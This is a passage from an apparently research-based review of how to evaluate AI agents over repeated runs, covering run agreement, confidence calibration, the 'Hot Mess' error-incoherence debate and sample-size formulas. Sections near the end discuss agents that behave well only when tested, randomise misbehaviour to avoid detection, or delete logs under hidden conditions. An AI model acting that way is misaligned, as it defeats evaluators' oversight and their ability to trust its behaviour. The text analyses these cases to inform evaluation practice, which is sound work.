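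With Qwen2.5-3B, TrACE was as accurate as always sampling four or eight candidates and used 33% to 65% fewer calls. But in the simulated house, every method succeeded 36.7% of the time, including the agent that made a single call per step. That agent used six calls per task, while TrACE used 15 or 16. TrACE saved computing there only compared with always sampling four or eight candidates, which used more calls without improving the success rate.

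The results were more promising with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Sethi's later experiment on 60 tasks in the same simulated house, TrACE raised the success rate from 86.7% to 93.3% with about twice as many calls. That is four more successes and no new failures, but a difference of four tasks is again too small to rule out luck.

Agreement between runs is a more dependable guide to when to stop sampling than to whether the answer is right. Ding calculated that stopping once the answers had converged would have cut the number of samples from 50 to about 20 on average, with the same error rate. Stopping early leaves the error rate unchanged as long as further samples would not change the majority answer, which is also the case when a model is consistently wrong.

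Agreement on early actions may not predict the final result. Sethi found that steps with high agreement were more common in successful tasks. But Mehta found that agreement on the second action was close to guessing as a predictor of whether the final majority answer would be right, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60. Agents may start differently and still find the same fact.

Agreement can also change while quality stays the same. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studies how agents should recover from a failed step and measures how often independent tests select the same best action. When the number of samples per action rose from one to four, this agreement fell to a fifth of its earlier level, while the success rate stayed at about 76%. With one sample each, many actions tie because they all succeed or all fail, which makes the tests appear to agree.

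### Predicting disagreement from one run

Repeating every task is expensive, so in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) tried to predict from a single run how likely a model was to give the same answer again. They had OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, answer each question ten times and recorded how often its answers matched. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that frequency from the question, reasoning and answer in one run.

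For OLMo, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.57. For a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, it was 0.74, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 when they predicted the shares from the same reasoning. The trained model also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power estimated for those two models. Without the reasoning text, OLMo's correlation fell to 0.32, so the reasoning contains information about consistency that the larger models didn't pick up.

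The predictor did not work well on new kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of three datasets and tested it on the third, repeating this for each dataset. The correlations were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12, and rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19 after brief further training on the new dataset. A developer would therefore still need repeated runs of tasks like its own to train the predictor. The predictor also estimates consistency rather than correctness, so a mistake that the model always makes should get a high score.

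### Asking the agent how confident it is

The easiest sign of error to obtain is the agent's own confidence in its result. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency scores appeared earlier, also asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Calibration, or how closely those ratings match actual success rates, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separate successes from failures, has generally improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

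Calibration can improve even if an agent gets no better at recognising its errors. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated if its success rate rises from 50% to 85%, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Faulty tasks also distort calibration. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the airline tasks with known errors, calibration improved, because some agents that had looked overconfident had been right.

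Mehta compared stated confidence directly with disagreement, using 100 questions and five runs of each.

| Model | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Stated confidence was close to guessing at identifying errors, and adding it to the disagreement measure didn't improve the results. Measuring disagreement takes more compute, though, because it requires five full runs, while a confidence rating requires only one extra question in a single run.

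Other tests give mixed results. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own progress while acting in a physical or simulated environment. They were generally overconfident, and the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 depending on the model and the type of judgment. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that confidence was too high to use as a probability but still useful for ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' confidence during runs of up to 50 steps did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

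Lin and colleagues also point out that accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole run. Suppose a run takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 90% chance of success. With these same ten ratings, the run succeeds 35% of the time if the steps fail independently, but 90% of the time if they all succeed or fail together.

A developer can train a separate program to estimate a run's chance of success. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 statistics from the probabilities that a model assigned to its tokens during a run, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. They then used runs with known outcomes to fit a simple statistical model that estimates the chance of success from these statistics.

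On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 66 points for the agent's own ratings to 3. The AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The agent was usually wrong on these questions, so the program could remove most of the gap by giving nearly every answer a low chance of being right. On GPQA, the AUROC rose more, from 0.59 to 0.71. The method needs token probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

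### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a user should learn from seeing runs agree. The odds of an error are the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. Agreement changes them as follows:

$$\text{odds after agreement} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}$$

The same rule holds for disagreement. The published figures from Mehta and Ding are enough to calculate both effects. Agreement means that all three runs gave the same answer for GPT-5, and that at least 80% of 50 answers matched for GPT-4.1.

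| | GPT-5 on HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer wrong | 20% | 52% |
| Runs agree when it is right | 61% | 83% |
| Runs agree when it is wrong | 33% | 71% |
| Wrong when runs agree | 12% | 48% |
| Wrong when runs disagree | 30% | 65% |

Agreement lowered the odds of an error more for GPT-5 (multiplying them by 0.54) than for GPT-4.1 (0.85). Disagreement multiplied the odds by about 1.7 for both, though this match may be a coincidence, since the models, questions and definitions of agreement all differ. But agreement should generally become less useful as a model becomes more consistent, because users learn very little from it if it accompanies nearly all answers, including most of the wrong ones. Disagreement can remain informative, but it flags fewer errors. It flagged about 67% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 29% of GPT-4.1's.

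Consistent failure is common in coding agents too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Those 28 tasks account for 224 failed runs, nearly 60% of the total. Comparing the outcomes of repeated runs would not have flagged any of these failures.

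Disagreement is also harder to interpret in code than in answers to factual questions, because two patches can look different and both fix the bug. Mehta ran the four models on 50 coding tasks as well, but has success rates for only ten of them, so that experiment can't show whether disagreement predicts failed patches.

Disagreement between runs is most useful as a sign of error when the agent's mistakes vary from run to run and it is easy to tell whether two results are equivalent. A user who sees such disagreement has good reason to check the answer or withhold it. Agreement shows only that the agent would probably give the same answer again. To find out whether that answer is right, the user needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, such as running the code or looking up the fact.

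## Random and systematic failure

Some of an agent's failures are random and disappear when it tries again, while others are systematic and come back every time. The difference matters for safety as well as debugging, because an agent that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend should keep failing in the same direction, while one that loses track of its work should fail differently from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs to measure how much of a model's error is random and how much is systematic.

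### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The total error is the sum of a part from consistent mistakes (bias) and a part from scatter between runs (variance):

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error over a set of questions that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes in every run. Near 1, its average answer is almost right, and its errors come from individual runs differing from that average.

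Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The questions came from GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models also worked as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers took three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those two tests includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the variation between identical runs.

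### When a run can only pass or fail

Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. The target is 1 and the average result is p, so the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single pass/fail task, error-incoherence equals the success rate. Agents that succeed 90% and 10% of the time score 0.9 and 0.1, although their results have the same variance. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent is erratic. If an agent's success rate improves from 50% to 99%, its error-incoherence nearly doubles, while the chance that two of its runs disagree falls from 50% to 2%. If it succeeds every time, it has no error, so the measure is undefined.

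For a set of tasks with success probabilities $p_i$, the measure becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The coding results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply that if an agent retried the task from a randomly chosen failed run, its chance of success would be between 0.11 and 0.15 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, and between 0.15 and 0.20 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. At least four in five of those agents' failed runs would therefore fail again.

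### Unit tests and multiple choice

The pass/fail version treats all failures alike, so an agent that fails in a different way every time still scores 0. Hägele and colleagues used measures that distinguish between failures. For SWE-bench, they scored each unit test separately. Suppose a task has ten tests and the agent breaks exactly one at random in every run. It never completes the task, so its pass/fail score is 0. But each test passes 90% of the time, so the agent's unit-test score is 0.9.

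Multiple-choice questions work similarly. The researchers report the Brier score, a squared-error measure, alongside their main one. On the Brier score, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0, and a model that picks at random among three wrong options has an error-incoherence of 1/3.

Their main measure for these questions uses logarithms of probabilities. They asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option, and the error depends on the probability given to the right option. If a model gives the right option a probability of 60% in every run, its variance is zero and its whole error counts as bias, although the model may only be unsure. Errors in the answer key also count as bias, because the calculation assumes the key is right.

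Open-ended safety questions had no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how scattered those lists were.

### Why longer runs have more random errors

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the average length of the model's reasoning across questions, and with the number of actions across coding tasks.

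Lower accuracy on the longer questions doesn't explain the trend by itself. In the pass/fail case, if all the questions in a group are equally hard, lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence. But if the questions in a group differ in difficulty, error-incoherence can rise as accuracy falls. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always misses the other five, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Its error-incoherence on those 100 questions is 0. If it gets each of 100 hard questions right 60% of the time, its error-incoherence on them is 0.6. Questions that need more reasoning are generally harder, so difficulty may account for much of the trend.

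To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs of each question at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was similar in the two halves. This rules out the simplest explanation, that long runs have higher error-incoherence only because they come from harder questions.

It doesn't establish that length causes the randomness, though. Short and long runs can have the same average accuracy but differ in accuracy on individual tasks. If short runs succeed 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, and long runs succeed 50% of the time on both, each group averages 50%, but error-incoherence is 0.18 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

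A run may also be long because something has already gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. The question itself may also be responsible, since a longer argument can make a case for any of the options where a short one may support only one or two.

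The experiments with reasoning budgets also suggest that length itself doesn't make errors more random. A larger budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model tested except Sonnet 4, and accuracy improved. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with larger budgets are better at going back to correct their mistakes. A run that takes longer than usual for its task is still a useful warning sign, but there is little reason to think that cutting runs short would make errors more consistent.

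Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Larger models

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Among the Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent on the hardest questions.

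Two other kinds of evidence pointed towards more incoherence. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. In an earlier survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, AI models and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

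The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that larger models were equally or more coherent in most experiments. It also argues that the small networks' bias shows a lack of ability, so it can't stand in for a wrong goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that error incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two are the survey and the small networks, and the third, the only one with real language models, gave mixed results. The evidence supports his more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

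### Objections and replies

The measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how much error there is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but the total is so small that the model could still be very good at pursuing a harmful goal. In the pass/fail case, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs scores 0.999. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

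Sohl-Dickstein accepted the example of the broken model but said the first model would be in a much better position than one with mostly systematic errors. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it would not do so consistently across runs or over time. He also pointed out that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to influence how that error divides into bias and variance, so the division is worth measuring.

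His first point holds only if the errors the test measures include the harmful behaviour. Errors on science questions are mostly slips and misconceptions, and an agent that makes random errors there may still have a consistent harmful habit elsewhere. Harder questions also produce more slips without giving a model more reason to pursue a hidden goal, so variance's share of the error could rise with difficulty whatever the model's goals.

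Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem. According to the critical post, the researchers assume away models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model fits the framework, because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias. That is correct by definition, but a model that behaves well whenever it might be caught will produce no such errors in a test, so the test will detect no bias. If the model also makes a few unintended mistakes, the measured error-incoherence could be close to 1.

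Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between what developers trained for and what they wanted. Where there is a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because training reduces the other sources of error. The study therefore leaves out the cause of systematic failure that most concerns them, and its results provide little evidence about how common such failures will be.

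A single figure also combines failures with different causes. On the *SaaS-Bench* task with scores from 0 to 0.679, the agent's best run got stuck in one application but carried on in the other applications. In its worst run, the agent never engaged with the task. Both runs add to the same variance, but an engineer would have to fix a different fault in each. Agents may also forget an instruction from early in a session or fail to check something they could have looked up. An engineer could test for forgetting by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and for a failure to check by prompting the agent to look for more information.

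Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without qualification. Replying to the critical post, one of the researchers said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

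The later version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "error-incoherence", and its ICLR abstract describes the effect of scale as "task and experiment dependent". Hägele and colleagues changed their blog post more. They now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, call the effect of length their most robust finding, and list the need for well-defined targets as a limitation. But the later abstract still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That prediction goes well beyond what results from exam questions and coding tasks can support.

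### Success and variance on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how success varied with task length. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 53% on longer tasks.

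The effect depended on the type of work. With partial credit, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors at each step were independent. They predict success on the half-hour to two-hour tasks by raising a model's success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. But when we applied this rule to all ten models, only two did worse than predicted, and the average success rate was 51%, compared with a prediction of 45%. The rule is also crude, because the longer tasks are different tasks, not just more steps of the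 same ones.

Researchers measured how variance changes with task length by dividing the variance on tasks over half an hour by the variance on shorter tasks. The four strongest models had ratios between 2.37 and 2.60, and the weakest had 0.26. The researchers conclude that a high ratio indicates capability, because strong models sometimes succeed on long tasks while weak ones nearly always fail.

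However, this variance is across tasks rather than across repeated runs of the same task. The ratio mostly reflects the average success rates. The last column of the table gives the ratio that those rates alone would produce, using p(1 − p) as the variance for each group of tasks.

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported ratio | Ratio from success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
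| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A strong model's success rate falls towards 50% on longer tasks, which raises the variance, and a weak model's falls towards zero, which lowers it. A model that always solved 94% of the shorter tasks and 83% of the longer ones, and never solved the rest, would have a variance ratio of 2.5 even though every run of a given task had the same outcome. The study is therefore not evidence that strong models become less consistent from run to run as tasks get longer. Measuring the share of tasks on which the three runs had different outcomes would test this directly.

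The ratio is also not a good guide for choosing a model. A model that succeeded 94% of the time at every task length would be a better choice than any in the study, but its ratio would be only about 1. Khanal and colleagues recommend models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high ratio, so their advice would exclude it.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes a more general version of the idea, that runs vary most when a task is at the edge of an agent's ability. On much easier tasks every run should find the same good solution, and on much harder ones every run should fail in the same way. For pass/fail results this is partly arithmetic, since the variance is largest at a 50% success rate. With graded scores it could be false, so *Fork-and-Flush* proposes testing it with logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty. If the idea is right, a wide spread suggests that a task is neither trivial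 nor hopeless for a particular agent, whether that agent is weak or strong.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for disorder within single runs, which they call meltdown. They found it most often in two of the strongest models, one of which, DeepSeek V3, had meltdowns in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. But their detector flags a run when the tools used within five calls become varied enough, which requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests could therefore be flagged, while one stuck repeating the same call would not be. The higher rate among strong models may partly reflect ordinary work with several tools.

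### What the spread can't show about intent

A narrow spread can hide a consistent mistake, as it did when models agreed on wrong answers to science questions. It can also hide an agent that behaves well only when tested. An agent that recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them will show no errors and no spread, just like an agent that always behaves well, so repeating the test can't distinguish them. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 could identify traditional tests almost every time when asked.

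An agent may fail the same way in every run because it misreads a label, lacks a tool or runs out of memory, so consistent failure isn't evidence of a hidden goal. All of these failures count as bias in the statistical sense.

A wide spread doesn't rule out intent. An agent could follow a fixed rule that depends on something the evaluator hasn't controlled. If the agent deletes its logs only when a certain service is down, and the service is down in 10% of runs, the deletions will look like a random fault. Its error-incoherence will be 0.9, although its behaviour is completely predictable once we know the rule.

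An agent could also vary its behaviour on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, and an agent that wanted to avoid detection might misbehave in only a few runs for a similar reason. It might also reach the same harmful result through different actions each time.

Evidence about intent has to come from changing the conditions and reading the trajectories, because the spread of outcomes under fixed conditions can't provide it. If an agent misbehaves more when it has something to gain, or less when it believes someone is watching, that suggests the misbehaviour has a purpose.

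## How many runs to make, what to report and when to investigate

The right number of runs depends on the decision they will inform. A company with a coding agent may want to get one good fix for a bug today, estimate how many fixes its staff will have to redo, get some assurance that the agent won't delete a database, or find out whether a rival agent is better. Ten runs are plenty for getting one good fix, but they give almost no assurance that the agent won't delete a database.

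When only one good result is needed, a few attempts can provide much of the benefit of many. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best rule-abiding program out of ten raised the median score by 0.0136, while keeping the best of three raised it by 0.0081. The extra attempts mostly protected against bad luck, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

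If an agent succeeds about half the time on a task, an evaluator needs about 96 runs to estimate its success rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 384 to estimate it to within 5.

Ruling out a rare harm takes even more runs. If the harm never occurs in 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs if the harm never occurs, or about 4,700 if it occurs once. These runs should cover as many different tasks as possible.

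### Comparing two agents

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of Δ between two agents' true average scores, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from one run to the next. After n runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The usual test declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations, which limits false positives to 5%. For a real difference to pass that test 80% of the time, it must be 0.84 standard deviations larger again, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

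$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Bjarnason and colleagues apply this to SWE-bench Verified, where the median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent (15.7 × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8), and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so the totals are 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent. A 10-point difference may need only one run.

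Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the same formula to calculate that telling two scaffolds apart on their single task would take 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash. The number of runs depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation. The gap was 0.64 standard deviations on GLM-5.3 and 0.38 on GLM-5.3 Flash. One point on SWE-bench Verified is 0.67 standard deviations, so detecting it takes 36 runs, almost as many as the GLM-5.3 comparison. Nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified because each score is already an average over 500 attempts, so chance affects it less.

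The researchers picked those gaps after seeing the results, and the widest gap among noisy averages tends to overstate the true gap. They advise choosing in advance the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team that would switch scaffolds only for a gain of 0.01 would need about 18 runs of each scaffold.

### More tasks or more runs

The nine-run figure applies to those 500 tasks and no others, because σ measures only the luck of repeating them. A company cares about its own bugs. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks n that covers both kinds of uncertainty:

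$$n = \frac{2.80^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs per task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-task variances. The new term, ω², measures how much the gap between the agents' success probabilities varies from task to task. It is zero if the gap is the same on every task.

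This example compares two agents like the one in the earlier 500-task example, assuming that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Each agent's within-task and between-task variances are both about 0.113, so ω² is 2 × 0.113 × (1 − 0.8), or about 0.045. The table gives the smallest difference between the agents that an evaluator would detect 80% of the time.

| Runs of each task | On these 500 tasks | On tasks of the same kind |
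|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.7 points |

An evaluator could reliably detect a 2-point advantage on new tasks by running about 5,300 tasks once each, which takes only 18% more attempts than running these 500 tasks nine times. No number of runs on the 500 tasks alone would be enough. An evaluator who wants to generalise should therefore add tasks while good ones are available. Extra runs are the better choice when new tasks are expensive to write and check, when the question concerns one particular task, or when the evaluator is studying consistency.

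*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", across similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Both agents should attempt the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel. If each agent in the example had its own 500 tasks and ran each one nine times, the smallest detectable difference would be 6.3 points instead of 3.3. With one run of each task, using the same tasks helps less (6.5 points instead of 8.4), because it doesn't cancel the random variation between runs.

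Miller's example of pairing contains an error. It assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between runs on the same question. Pairing then halves the variance of the difference between their scores, from 1/6 to 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. Its advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is based on the 1/9 figure. With the correct variance, detecting the same 3-point difference takes about 730 questions, though agents would need more because their scores vary between runs.

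To compute the interval, the evaluator first averages each agent's runs on each task, then takes the difference $d_i$ between the two averages. With n tasks and an overall difference $\bar d$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

Clustering the runs by task means that 4,500 attempts at 500 tasks count as 500 observations. If several tasks come from the same code repository, their difficulty may also be correlated, so the evaluator should cluster by repository.

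An evaluator who has only one run of each task can still compare two agents using McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It uses only the tasks on which the agents' results differ. If agent A alone solves b tasks and agent B alone solves c, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that in a set of 500 tasks, A solves 70 that B fails and B solves 60 that A fails, so A leads by 2 percentage points. McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is 0.62, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 130 tasks that only one agent solves, A would need a lead of 4.8 points to reach significance. Two runs of the same agent in the earlier example would differ on about 112 tasks by chance alone.

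Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A score from one run per question is as uncertain as before, and more runs per question can't reduce that uncertainty.

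### Small samples and long leaderboards

Much of this advice comes from Miller's 2024 paper, and later work has mostly refined it for small or complicated datasets. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook intervals Miller recommends are too narrow for small samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly in their tests.

NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, an agent's log-odds of success on a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty, and the model assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. If that assumption is about right, the mixed model gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than plain averages do. It can also separate inconsistency from difficulty. The 22 AI models that NIST tested averaged about 83% both on a set of questions about tables and on a set about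 logical fallacies. On the table questions, they answered any one question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. NIST used question-and-answer benchmarks, so the gain in precision is still unproven for agents.

Software now makes these calculations easy, but users should check its assumptions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the evalstats package and states that it doesn't report validation of the package's intervals for repeated runs. Evaluators can check these intervals themselves by simulating agents with known success rates and counting how often the 95% intervals contain the true rate.

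Leaderboards add the problem of many comparisons. Ten equally good agents make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs will appear to differ at the 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Strong agents cause a different problem because they leave few failures to fix, as in Sethi's maths experiment. A significant result requires at least six improvements, so if a method fixes half of all failures, the original agent must fail about 15 tasks for there to be a reasonable chance of a significant result. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would need to attempt about 300 tasks to fail that many.

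### A minimum report

A reader who wants to check a score or reuse it needs at least the following:

- the number of tasks, how the evaluator chose them, and the number of runs of each
- the model version, provider, scaffold, prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, time and memory limits, and dates
- the result of every run on every task
- an interval for each score, with a statement of whether it covers only these tasks or others of the same kind
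- pass@1, together with pass@k and pass^k for a k that matches how people will use the agent
- the number of discarded runs, the reasons, and the score with those runs included
- how often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails work, compared with human judgement
- the cost per run, including failed runs

Results for each task are the most valuable thing to report. In the 500-task example, the share of tasks on which two runs disagree would narrow the standard deviation of the benchmark score to between about 1.4 and 1.6 points, assuming that luck is independent between tasks. With only the total scores from ten full runs, it could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.7 points.

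Discarding runs can hide a difference in reliability. In the flight-delay study, GLM-5.3 had higher average scores than the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash among the runs that produced a working, rule-abiding program. But GLM-5.3 produced such a program in only 144 of 156 runs, compared with 150 of 156 for GLM-5.3 Flash. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but a buyer would want to see it.

Scaffolds can differ more in cost than in quality. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that one run of the flight task would cost $0.08 through one scaffold and $1.86 through another, with the same model on the same service. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the service could reuse from its cache.

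Official guidance covers much of this list. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises evaluators to run several trials of each item, report uncertainty, record the settings and provider, keep full logs, check automated graders against human judgements, and state whether they used pass@k, a majority vote or an average. It does not specify how many trials to run or ask evaluators to publish each result. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although it notes that many of the practices apply to them.

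As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Separating the two is sound, because tuning on the final test inflates the score, but this split makes small differences harder to detect on small benchmarks. With 500 tasks, a 25% share leaves 125 for the final score, which doubles the smallest detectable difference compared with using all 500. The guidance also says that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with few tasks should tune on a smaller share of them.

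NIST AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on running benchmarks, was still a draft when the Network cited it in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and want reports to include the variance on each task and the severity of failures.

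Measuring consistency takes at least two runs per task, and two are enough across a large benchmark. Five runs per task are harder to justify as a general rule, since an evaluator who wants an accurate average would often do better to run more tasks instead.

Laboratories disclose some items on the list. OpenAI gives the size of its coding simulation in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and explains in the card for GPT-5.6 why nobody could fairly check the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has published benchmark scores under six memory settings, though in an engineering article rather than a system card. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example of how to handle discarded runs, because it gives separate estimates with cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out.

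### Patterns that call for a closer look

The table lists six patterns in repeated runs and the first thing to check for each. The last column shows which patterns are supported by evidence and which rest on judgement.

| Pattern | First check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
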